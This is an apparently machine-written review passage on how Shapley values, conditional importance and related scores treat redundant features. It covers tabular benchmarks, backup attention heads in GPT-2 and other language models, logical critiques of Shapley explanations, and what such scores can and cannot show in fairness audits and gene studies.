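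For linear outcomes, Shapley values were the hardest target to rank with every predictor except XGBoost. Members of an averaged pair have equal true scores, so even a perfect ordering can't reach a rank correlation of 1. TabPFN-3 reached 0.92 for conditional importance, where the maximum is about 0.93, but only 0.73 for Shapley values, where the maximum is 0.95. Its Shapley results also differed greatly between scenarios. High correlation between features is a likely reason, because it brings the Shapley values of the three kinds of feature so close together that small errors can change their order, while their conditional importances still differ by large factors.

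With the foundation models, the magnitude errors were also largest for Shapley values, but with XGBoost they were larger for stand-alone importance on linear and nonlinear outcomes. But the errors for Shapley values aren't directly comparable with the others. The researchers ran SAGE with only 10 features because it requires a lot of computation, and each feature's share of the total is larger with 10 features than with 50, as are the errors. Much of the error also seems to come from SAGE itself. On linear outcomes, all six predictors had Shapley magnitude errors between 0.044 and 0.047, even though the elastic net predicted these outcomes far better than XGBoost. SAGE used only 128 rows to evaluate each model, while LOCO used 2,000.

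The hardest target therefore depended on the measure. With most predictors, Shapley values had the lowest rank recovery on linear outcomes, while conditional importance had the lowest support when the outcome depended on interactions. Shapley values may also be harder to recover than the study suggests, because SAGE used the true feature distribution. An analyst with real data would have to estimate that distribution, which introduces the errors that Olsen and colleagues measured.

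### Corr-SHAP and redundant features

El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, claim that their estimator gives redundant features less weight without introducing bias. It draws subsets of highly correlated features less often, then corrects for this by reweighting. Let $w(S)$ be the Shapley weight of a set and $q(S)$ the probability of drawing it. From $M$ draws, the estimate for feature $j$ is

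$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{w(S_m)}{q(S_m)} \big[ v(S_m \cup \{j\}) - v(S_m) \big]}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{w(S_m)}{q(S_m)}}.$$

If the method draws a set half as often, each draw of that set counts twice as much, so with enough draws the penalty on correlated subsets cancels out and the estimate approaches the ordinary Shapley value for $v$. The penalty can change how noisy the estimate is, but it can't remove the credit that the Shapley value gives to redundant features.

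The value function affects the scores. Corr-SHAP assumes the features are normal and by default replaces each absent feature with its expected value given the present ones. This resembles the observational value function but isn't the same for nonlinear models. Suppose a model predicts 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.99. If $x_1$ is absent and $x_2$ is 0.1, the probability that $x_1$ is positive is about 76 percent, so the observational value is 0.76. The expected value of $x_1$ is 0.099, which is positive, so Corr-SHAP uses a value of 1.

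In the experiments, Corr-SHAP shifted credit towards redundant features. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ were near-copies of it. Corr-SHAP spread the credit evenly over all four, while the other methods gave most of it to $x_1$ or $x_2$. Giving most of the credit to $x_1$ is correct for a model that relies on $x_1$, although El Hamdi and colleagues describe the concentrated scores as a failure. Any accurate estimator of the observational value function would spread credit evenly over near-copies. In data on diabetes patients, Corr-SHAP likewise gave more credit to insulin, which is correlated with glucose.

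El Hamdi and colleagues also claim that the estimates are less variable, but their results don't establish this. They report that the median ratio of Corr-SHAP to Kernel SHAP scores was 1.00 on all four datasets, which shows only that the scores have a similar overall size. Their plots show how scores vary between cases and features, but testing the claim would require repeating the estimation for the same case. They could also have compared the estimates with exact Shapley values, since the largest dataset had 15 features, giving only 32,768 subsets.

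The theoretical error bound doesn't establish how accurate the estimates are, because its proof assumes that the expected estimate, given the weights, equals the true Shapley value. This isn't true in general, since the weights depend on which subsets the method drew.

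## What do the scores say about redundant parts of a neural network?

The same scores apply to the parts of a trained network if $V(S)$ is the network's performance on a task with only the parts in $S$ active. Redundant parts cause the same problems as redundant features. They also cause a new one because switching off one part changes the input to later parts, some of which may then contribute more to performance, whereas deleting a column from a table leaves the other columns unchanged.

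### Ablation and restoration

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running total for each position in a text, and every layer reads the totals and adds to them. Its attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers also study finer parts, such as latents. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and a latent is the strength of one direction.

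*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) gives every attention head a gate. The value of a set of heads is the network's score on a task with only that set's gates open, minus its score with all gates closed. One common experiment ablates a single head in the intact network, which measures the head's contribution when it is added last, or its conditional importance. Another restores a single head in a network whose other heads are all off, which measures its stand-alone importance. The Shapley value also includes the head's contributions to all the sets in between.

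Unlike LOCO, ablation doesn't refit the model. The remaining heads keep the weights they learned alongside the removed one, so ablation measures how much this network relies on the head, not how well a retrained network could do without it. Contributions can be negative because some heads make the right answer less likely.

The researcher must also decide what replaces an ablated head's output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a head's average output. They used averages over similar sentences instead. Either choice can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

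*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. It also proves that attention flow, a measure of how much attention can pass through the network's layers, is a Shapley value within each layer. But attention flow divides up attention rather than task performance, so it doesn't predict the effect of an ablation on performance.

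### A main head and its backup

Suppose head A normally gives the network the right answer, and a later head B writes the same answer only when A's is missing. Performance is 1 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. In a second network, both heads always write the answer, and the network needs only one. Each set of heads has the same $V$ in both networks, so no score computed from $V$ can distinguish them. The table compares them with a third network, in which B does nothing.

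| | B duplicates A | B is a backup for A | B is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ with A only, B only, both | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Conditional importance of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| What A and B write in the intact run | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Duplication and backup are equivalent for shrinking the network, since in both cases one head can be removed but not both. But they are very different explanations of how the network normally produces its answer. If B is a backup, A does all the work in the intact network, and B's score of ½ reflects work that B would do only if A were damaged.

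Recording what each head writes in the intact run distinguishes a duplicate from a backup, but not a backup from an irrelevant head, because neither of those writes anything. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They construct a network in which a backup and an irrelevant head have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect while the main head is present. No score based on those measurements can tell the two apart, but ablating each one after removing the main head can.

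Freezing is a more direct test of compensation. The researcher removes A while holding B at its output from the intact run. Performance stays at 1 if B is a duplicate, because B's output in that run was 1, and falls to 0 if B is a backup, because its output was 0.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John hands a drink to. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the network scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

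Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, though the researchers had expected the network to fail without them. Other heads then began to affect the output directly, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest as backups. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, but the other four behaved differently, including two that copied both names equally.

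The backups are easy to overlook in the intact network. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit of 26 heads with a simpler one that left out the backups and the heads that oppose the right name. When they ablated every head outside the circuit being tested, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the whole network's logit difference, and the full circuit within 0.46. But the simpler circuit did much worse at predicting how the network would respond to further ablations. Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A search for the ablations where the circuit and the network differed most found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

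Gong and colleagues revisited the three name movers in 2026. Removing them lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11 percent, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. About a third of the backups' contribution after the removal was therefore already present before it, as with duplicates, and the other two thirds was compensation. When the researchers froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the compensation affects performance. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

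They also propose finding backups by scoring each head on how much its ablation effect grows after the analyst removes a chosen set of main heads. In their test, a randomly chosen backup outscored a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing sixteen other sets of three heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, did not reveal the backups. However, the analyst must already know the main heads, and the score doesn't separate duplicates from backups. In the two-head example, B's ablation effect grows from 0 to 1 whether B is a duplicate or a backup.

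The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. The score agreed with the repair measured by freezing in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method to choose heads to add to incomplete circuits in eight other models. The chosen heads did better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the heads next in line for the same role, a stronger comparison, in only five.

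### Replacement and released opposition

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns to cope without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's effect on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network,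 changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues identify two reasons why ablating an attention layer can lower the predicted word's logit by less than the layer contributed. Sometimes another attention layer adds more, like a backup. But some late layers normally lower the logit, and they lower it less when earlier layers contribute less to it. This second response doesn't replace the lost contribution. Suppose head A adds 2 to the right answer's logit and a later head N subtracts half of whatever A adds. The logit is 2 with A alone, 0 with N alone and 1 with both. Ablating A lowers the logit from 1 to 0, although A added 2, so half the damage seems to have been repaired. But N has only stopped subtracting, and no other head has taken over A's job.

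The scores can show this kind of opposition. A has a Shapley value of 1.5 and a conditional importance of 1, while N has −0.5 and −1. N's negative scores mean the network does better on this task without it, whereas a backup never scores below zero in the two-head example. A gap between direct and total effect is therefore not enough to show that a part is redundant.

Both responses occur in GPT-2's name-copying task. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that oppose the right name account for 39 percent of the compensation after the name movers are removed. The backup heads work by a different mechanism. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured single heads in Pythia-1B, another language model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to compensation, but it was incomplete, so the logits still changed by a small,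 noticeable amount.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is a fixed response that already operates in the intact network. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. Instead of switching these core neurons off, the researchers varied their activity by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal activity, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activity it would have for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later part $r$ supported the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

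$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a part a counterweight when $\gamma_r$ is negative, which means its support for the right verdict grows as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 parts they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

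This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after damage, at least for these parts and tasks. It doesn't show that every counterweight opposes the answer in the intact network, because a part with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 at dose 0, just like the backup in the table. Gong and colleagues found that the GPT-2 backups they measured already supported the right name before any ablation, and that the backups' response grew as they removed more name movers. Both studies are compatible with a gradual response.

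Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, amounts to a different dose for each prompt. Closing a gate can therefore remove most of the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another, and the value function $V$ averages over these different interventions.

Compensation may be weak or absent in other tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to tell living from non-living things, then searched the rest of each network for a replacement. It found no compact circuit that could do the task. The paper acknowledges that a backup spread over many parts could still exist, but the result shows that findings about one GPT-2 circuit may not apply to other circuits.

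### Shapley values for attention heads

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets, so researchers have to sample them. *Shapley Head Pruning* proposes the gates described above to find heads that interfere with performance in multilingual models. Its value function is performance on validation data in one target language, so the same head can score differently in different languages. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) applies the approach to tests of linguistic knowledge. To save computation, it stops sampling a head once the sign of the head's score is sufficiently certain, and it ignores a head's contributions when fewer than half of the heads remain active.

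The second shortcut leaves out small sets of heads, which moves the scores of redundant heads towards conditional importance. Suppose a head has one exact duplicate, and the researcher removes heads one at a time in random order. The head contributes 1 if its duplicate is already gone and 0 otherwise. Over complete orderings, the duplicate goes first half the time, so the head gets the usual Shapley value of ½. If we leave out the small sets by counting only the first half of the removals, on average only a quarter of the other heads are gone when this head's turn comes. Its score therefore falls to ¼, while a head that always contributes 1 still scores 1.

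Shapley values for attention heads can be computed without switching any heads off. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes a type of entropy for each head and feeds these values to a separate logistic regression. The SHAP values divide that regression's prediction among the heads, showing which ones carry a useful signal for the regression. The heads with the highest entropy carried the most. But a head could receive credit only because its entropy is correlated with another head's, even if it doesn't affect the language model's answer.

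### MinShap for latents and circuits

Zheng and Raskutti propose that MinShap, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution, could also find redundant latents, heads and circuits. Let $h(x)$ be the network's internal activity for input $x$, let $R_S$ be an operation that keeps only the parts in $S$, and let $g$ be the rest of the network. Their value function is the average output:

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(R_S(h(X)))\big].$$

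For a sparse autoencoder, $R_S$ sets the latents outside $S$ to zero and reconstructs the activity from those in $S$. For a circuit, it sets the output of every part outside $S$ to zero.

MinShap's theorem requires null monotonicity, meaning that a part that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition here from two assumptions. First, a part contributes nothing to $V$ exactly when adding it leaves the restricted activity unchanged. Second, a part that leaves the activity unchanged for one set also does so for every larger set.

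The first assumption rules out most of the redundancy that the method should find. Most autoencoders reconstruct activity as a sum, so adding latent $j$ changes the reconstruction by the latent's strength times its direction whenever the latent is active. For these autoencoders, the first assumption requires every latent that is ever active to change $V$, whatever other latents are present. Two latents that give the network the same information break this rule, because adding the second changes the activity but not the output. A latent that raises the output on some inputs and lowers it equally on others also breaks it, because $V$ is an average.

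Zheng and Raskutti argue that the condition should hold approximately because latents behave almost additively. But if their effects on the output added up exactly, each latent would contribute the same amount no matter which set it was added to. The Shapley value, conditional importance and the minimum would then be equal, and taking the minimum would serve no purpose except perhaps to reduce estimation error.

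For circuits, they assume that the parts behave roughly independently under ablation. They acknowledge that strong redundancy, interactions and reorganisation after ablation could violate null monotonicity, and the GPT-2 backups show that reorganisation does occur. All their experiments use tabular data, and they leave tests on neural networks to future work.

The two-head networks show what the rule would do. The table adds a third arrangement, in which two heads work in series and the network needs both.

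| Arrangement | Shapley value of each head | Conditional importance | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head and backup | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads in series | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap marks both heads as redundant in every row. This agrees with the definition in the first two rows, where null monotonicity holds because each head's contribution falls from 1 to 0 and never rises again. In the third row, null monotonicity fails, as it did for the exclusive-or coins, and MinShap would discard two heads that the network needs.

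The circuits that researchers describe often contain heads in series. For example, GPT-2's name movers depend on earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal from these earlier heads, the name movers paid more attention to the wrong name and less to the right one. Without that signal, a name mover probably adds little to the logit difference, so its smallest contribution could be near zero even in a network with no backups.

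Wang and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule to decide whether a head belongs in a circuit, searching for a large contribution rather than a small one. For each head, they look for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head in their circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This rule keeps both heads in all three arrangements above, including the backup, but it can't identify which heads the network could lose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that backup behaviour complicates the idea of a unique circuit. In the first two arrangements, A alone and B alone are each a smallest set that does the task, and neither $V$ nor any score computed from it gives a reason to prefer one.

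## What can an audit or a scientific study conclude from a score?

Auditors and scientists often want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a lender's model discriminates or whether a gene affects a disease. A score of zero can mean "no" in different senses: the feature doesn't improve prediction, the model doesn't use it, or changing it wouldn't change the outcome. A redundant feature often meets only one of these conditions.

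### What zero can mean

Raskutti and colleagues call each such condition a "null importance". The table applies four of them to cases like the ones in their paper.

| Feature | Predicts the outcome alone | Improves prediction given the rest | Model uses it | Setting it changes the outcome's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ in the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, with $X_3$ as the prediction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
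| One of two identical columns, with their mean as the prediction | Yes | No | Yes | The data can't show this |
| One exclusive-or coin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A symptom in a model that diagnoses a disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last entry for the coin is correct, even though flipping one coin always changes $Y$. If an experimenter sets one coin and leaves the other to chance, $Y$ is still +1 half the time. The simulation table lists such features as causally important, which contradicts the paper's definition.

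Some of the conditions imply others. If the ideal predictor doesn't use a feature, the feature can't improve prediction. The reverse fails for identical columns, but Raskutti and colleagues prove that it holds under certain assumptions, mainly that the features determine the outcome exactly and that no feature is a function of the others. These implications don't carry over to a fitted model, which may ignore a useful feature or use a useless one.

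If a feature is independent of the others and adds no information about the outcome once they are known, it is also uninformative alone. Exclusive-or shows that the reverse is false. The paper gives a second example, in which $Y$ equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a scrambled version of $X_1$, but it doesn't work because $X_1$ already determines $Y$, so $X_2$ can add nothing. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is independent of the outcome exactly when setting it has no effect on the outcome's distribution. Without random assignment, neither condition implies the other.

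A score also depends on the class of models used to compute it. Suppose $X_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, $X_2$ is its square, and $Y$ equals $X_2$. $X_1$ determines $Y$, so $X_2$ adds no information. But a linear regression on $X_1$ alone explains none of the variance in $Y$, and adding $X_2$ lets it explain all of it. LOCO with linear regression would therefore assign all of the variance to $X_2$ and none to $X_1$.

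The next table gives the conclusions that follow from exact population scores, with squared error and an ideal predictor in the first two rows.

| Score | If it is zero | If it is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance | The other features predict as well without this one | They don't |
| Shapley value of explained variance | The feature adds nothing to any set | It adds something to at least one set |
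| Interventional Shapley value of a prediction | Nothing certain, since contributions can cancel | The model uses the feature |
| Observational Shapley value of a prediction | Nothing certain, for the same reason | For at least one set of known features, learning this one changes the expected output |

Estimated zeros are weaker evidence. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour, using 300 molecular measurements from each of 461 tumours. The forest scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, so the measurements clearly contained information about tumour type, but MinShap gave all 300 a score of zero. The researchers attribute the zeros to correlation among the measurements, since the typical measurement had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match.

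### Irrelevance to a single decision

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define irrelevance logically. A set of features guarantees a model's decision if the decision stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose that guarantee. A feature is irrelevant to the decision if it belongs to no such minimal set.

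We can read one of their classifiers as a lending rule that approves people who have a steady income and either savings or a guarantor. The rule refuses an applicant who has a guarantor but no income or savings. The lack of income is enough for refusal, so savings and guarantor are both irrelevant.

The value function is the share of applicants the rule approves among those who have the same values for the features in $S$ as the applicant being explained. Huang and Marques-Silva make all eight combinations of values for the three features equally likely.

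| What we know about this applicant | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ⅜ |
| No savings | ¼ |
| Has a guarantor | ½ |
| No savings, has a guarantor | ½ |
| No income, with or without the other facts | 0 |

The guarantor adds ⅛ when it enters first, ¼ when it follows only savings, and 0 whenever income is already included. The first two cases have weights of ⅓ and ⅙, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{24} = \tfrac{1}{12}$, or 0.083. Savings gets −0.042 and income −0.417. The guarantor therefore has a positive score even though it is irrelevant, and in another example from the same paper, an irrelevant feature has the largest score of all.

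Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero because its contributions cancel, which makes a zero hard to interpret. In a second classifier, $x_3$ is a switch, and the output is $x_1$ when the switch is 0 and $x_2$ when it is 1. If all three features are 1, the output is 1. The switch is relevant, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ together guarantee the output. But it adds −¼ after $x_1$ alone, +¼ after $x_2$ alone and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is zero.

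Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions where a relevant feature scores zero exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, but this doesn't show that they are common. With five features, their lower bound is 14 such functions out of about 4.3 billion, though they describe their bounds as loose.

One objection is that the two approaches measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that someone who wants to reverse a decision by changing as few features as possible never needs to change an irrelevant one. This is a good reason not to use Shapley values as advice to a refused applicant, but it doesn't show that the values are wrong as averages. The guarantor decides the outcome for anyone with an income and no savings, and the Shapley value compares this applicant with the whole population. The guarantor therefore isn't a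 dummy, and the axioms don't require its score to be zero.

The dispute is also separate from the one about correlated features. All the inputs in these examples are independent, so the observational and interventional scores are the same.

Later papers, including *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), extend the criticism to regression models. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function so that the result is a Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a game where each set either wins or loses. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other Shapley-based measures that might fix the problem.

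If a set of features wins when its values guarantee the decision, income gets all the credit for the refusal in the lending example. In the switch example, $x_2$ gets ⅔ and the other two features get ⅙ each, as in the 300-dollar game. But redundant features still share credit. If a rule approves anyone with savings or a guarantor, savings and the guarantor each get ½ for an applicant who has both, although one would be enough for approval.

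### Auditing a lender that uses a proxy

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a protected group. The lender's model doesn't receive group membership as an input and approves exactly the applicants who live in the north of the city. Ninety-five percent of the group's members live in the south, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The lender therefore approves 5 percent of the group and 95 percent of the others.

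The model's output for a member of the group who lives in the south is 0, and its average output is ½, so the scores have to sum to −½.

| Score | Group membership | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Observational Shapley value | −0.225 | −0.275 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | −0.5 |

If the auditor instead measures how well the features predict the lender's decisions, group membership has zero conditional importance, because neighbourhood already determines every decision.

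The interventional score shows that the model doesn't use group membership, and the observational score shows that group membership is informative about the decision. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, though they note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can find proxies too. An auditor can compute both scores, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for four prediction tasks on US census data.

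Even together, these scores aren't enough to determine whether the model discriminates. In one extreme case, everyone in the north would repay a loan and nobody in the south would. In another, half of all applicants would repay, regardless of group or neighbourhood. The model and its input distribution are the same in both cases, so all the scores above are the same. In both cases, group membership adds nothing to neighbourhood as a predictor of repayment, so its conditional importance for repayment is also zero.

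Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness each require a different kind of importance to be zero for the protected attribute, so the verdict on the two cases depends on the definition used.

| Definition of fairness | Requirement | North repays, south doesn't | Repayment unrelated to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions are independent of the group | Fails | Fails |
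| Equalised odds | Decisions are independent of the group among people with the same repayment outcome | Holds | Fails |
| Individual fairness | Changing only the group in the model's input doesn't change the decision | Holds | Holds |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing the group in the world wouldn't change the decision | Depends on why the group and neighbourhood are correlated | Depends on the same thing |

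The auditor therefore has to choose a definition of fairness and test it directly. Comparing approval rates is enough to test demographic parity. Testing equalised odds also requires repayment outcomes, which lenders don't observe for the people they refuse. Testing counterfactual fairness requires causal knowledge.

Redundancy can also hide a proxy. Raskutti and colleagues describe a test that flags a feature if it carries information about the protected attribute that no other feature carries. The test flags neighbourhood when it is the only proxy. But if the data also contain a school district that corresponds exactly to the neighbourhood, the test flags neither column, because each makes the other redundant. The auditor would have to test the two columns as a group.

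A lender can also manipulate an audit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates when it fills in absent features. The resulting scores make these models look fair. An auditor can avoid this trick by testing a model's decisions on real applicants.

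### Credit risk and gene discovery

Chen and colleagues argue that the value function should suit the application. They support this view with two studies, one aimed at explaining a model and the other at learning about the world.

The first used loans from LendingClub, a site where people lend to one another. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank, and measured the fall in the model's log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

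The interventional version had to do better on this test because, in a linear model, its score for a feature is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. The observational version gives some of the credit to correlated features. The study confirms that interventional scores are the better guide to changing this model's output. It doesn't show that applicants who made those changes would be more likely to repay, and applicants can't change some features, such as age.

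The second study used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The gene data were real, but the researchers simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so that they would know which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value, and counted how many of the 40 appeared at or above each position in the ranking. Both versions of the Shapley value did better than chance, and the observational one found more of the true genes.

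The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, and sometimes it drops the gene that affects the outcome and keeps another. The interventional score of the dropped gene is then zero because the model doesn't use it, while the observational method gives it part of the credit. The observational method also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with one that has an effect, so a high observational score is a reason to test a gene in the laboratory but doesn't establish that the gene has an effect.

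Chen and colleagues also found a simpler solution. They kept the interventional scores but replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. This worked about as well as the lasso with observational scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas computing the observational scores took six hours on a laptop.

In real studies, researchers have no list of true genes to check against, and different methods can lead them to different experiments. In the tumour data from Raskutti and colleagues, the predicted tumour type changed sharply with the level of the protein beta-catenin, so a method that follows the model's response to its inputs scored the protein highly. A second method, which tests whether a feature is informative given all the others, found no evidence that the protein was. The two results are compatible because a model can rely on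 a protein that other measurements could replace.

### Choosing a quantity for the question

An analyst deciding whether to buy another measurement needs to know what it would add to the ones they already have. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, buying $X_2$ explains 1 more unit of variance for an analyst who has only $X_1$, and nothing more for one who has $X_3$. The Shapley value of $X_2$ is 5/6, which doesn't match the gain for either analyst.

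| Question | Quantity to use | Main error that redundancy causes |
|---|---|---|
| Can we drop this measurement? | Conditional importance, recalculated after each deletion, or the score of a whole group | Dropping several features that could each replace the others |
| Is a new measurement worth buying? | Its contribution to the measurements we already have | Paying for information we already have because the new measurement predicts well alone |
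| What does this fitted model use? | Interventional Shapley values, with a check for unrealistic inputs | Assuming that an unused feature has no influence, when the model uses its proxy |
| Which measurements carry a signal? | Stand-alone importance, the Shapley value of explained variance, or the largest contribution to any set | With the Shapley value, overlooking a signal because many copies share the credit |
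| What would change the outcome? | A causal effect, from an experiment or from defensible causal assumptions | Crediting a proxy, or dismissing a cause because a later feature carries its effect |
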